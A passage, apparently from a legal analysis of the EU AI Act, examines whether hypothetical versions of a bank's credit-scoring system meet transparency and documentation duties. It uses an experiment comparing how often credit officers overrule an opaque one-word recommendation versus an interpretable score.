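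If the check works and the bank can staff the reviews, this version could comply. The declaration of conformity has to cover the system with its safeguard in place, because Annex VI has no category for nearly compliant systems. The provider should make the check impossible to switch off by accident and log any change to it. A bank that deliberately disabled the check against the instructions would breach its duties as a deployer under Article 26.

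### A gap that documentation can't cure

Suppose version 3.0 replaces the score with a one-word recommendation, "accept" or "refuse", from the neural network that condenses account transactions. The provider knows that 10% of the recommendations are wrong but has found no pattern in the errors. Its engineers have tried several explanation methods and have re-run the network on altered transactions, but neither approach gives consistent results. The technical documentation describes all this well.

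To test whether the output is usable, the provider gives 20 credit officers 50 old applications each, together with the applicants' files. The 1,000 recommendations include 100 that the provider knows to be wrong. Another 20 officers assess the same applications with the score from the earlier version, which also points the wrong way in 100 cases:

| What officers see | Wrong recommendations or scores overruled | Right ones overruled |
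|---|---|---|
| The one-word recommendation | 12 of 100 | 108 of 900 (12%) |
| The score with its default risk and warnings | 45 of 100 | 54 of 900 (6%) |

Officers who see the recommendation overrule it equally often whether it is right or wrong, so their choices of when to overrule are no better than random. Because the sample of wrong recommendations is small, the true rate at which they overrule them could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, but even 20% would be far below the other group's rate. The comparison matters because reviewers often miss errors even in systems that are easy to interpret, so without the other group the provider could blame the officers.

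This version would probably fail Article 13(1), because officers have no basis for deciding when to follow the recommendation. A complete Annex IV entry would not help, because Article 11 requires documentation that demonstrates compliance, and an accurate account of why nobody can interpret the output would demonstrate non-compliance. A longer warning in the instructions would also fail, because an officer who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong still can't tell whether to follow the recommendation on a particular application.

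Even if the provider argued that no available method could have explained the network, it would still have to say why it abandoned the score, which officers could use. It could restore the score, replace the network with named features, or use the network only to select applications for an extra review. If it chose the extra review, officers should never see the network's recommendation, and every other application would still need a proper assessment. If the provider had already sold version 3.0 to banks for loan decisions, Article 20 would require it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to tell the banks.
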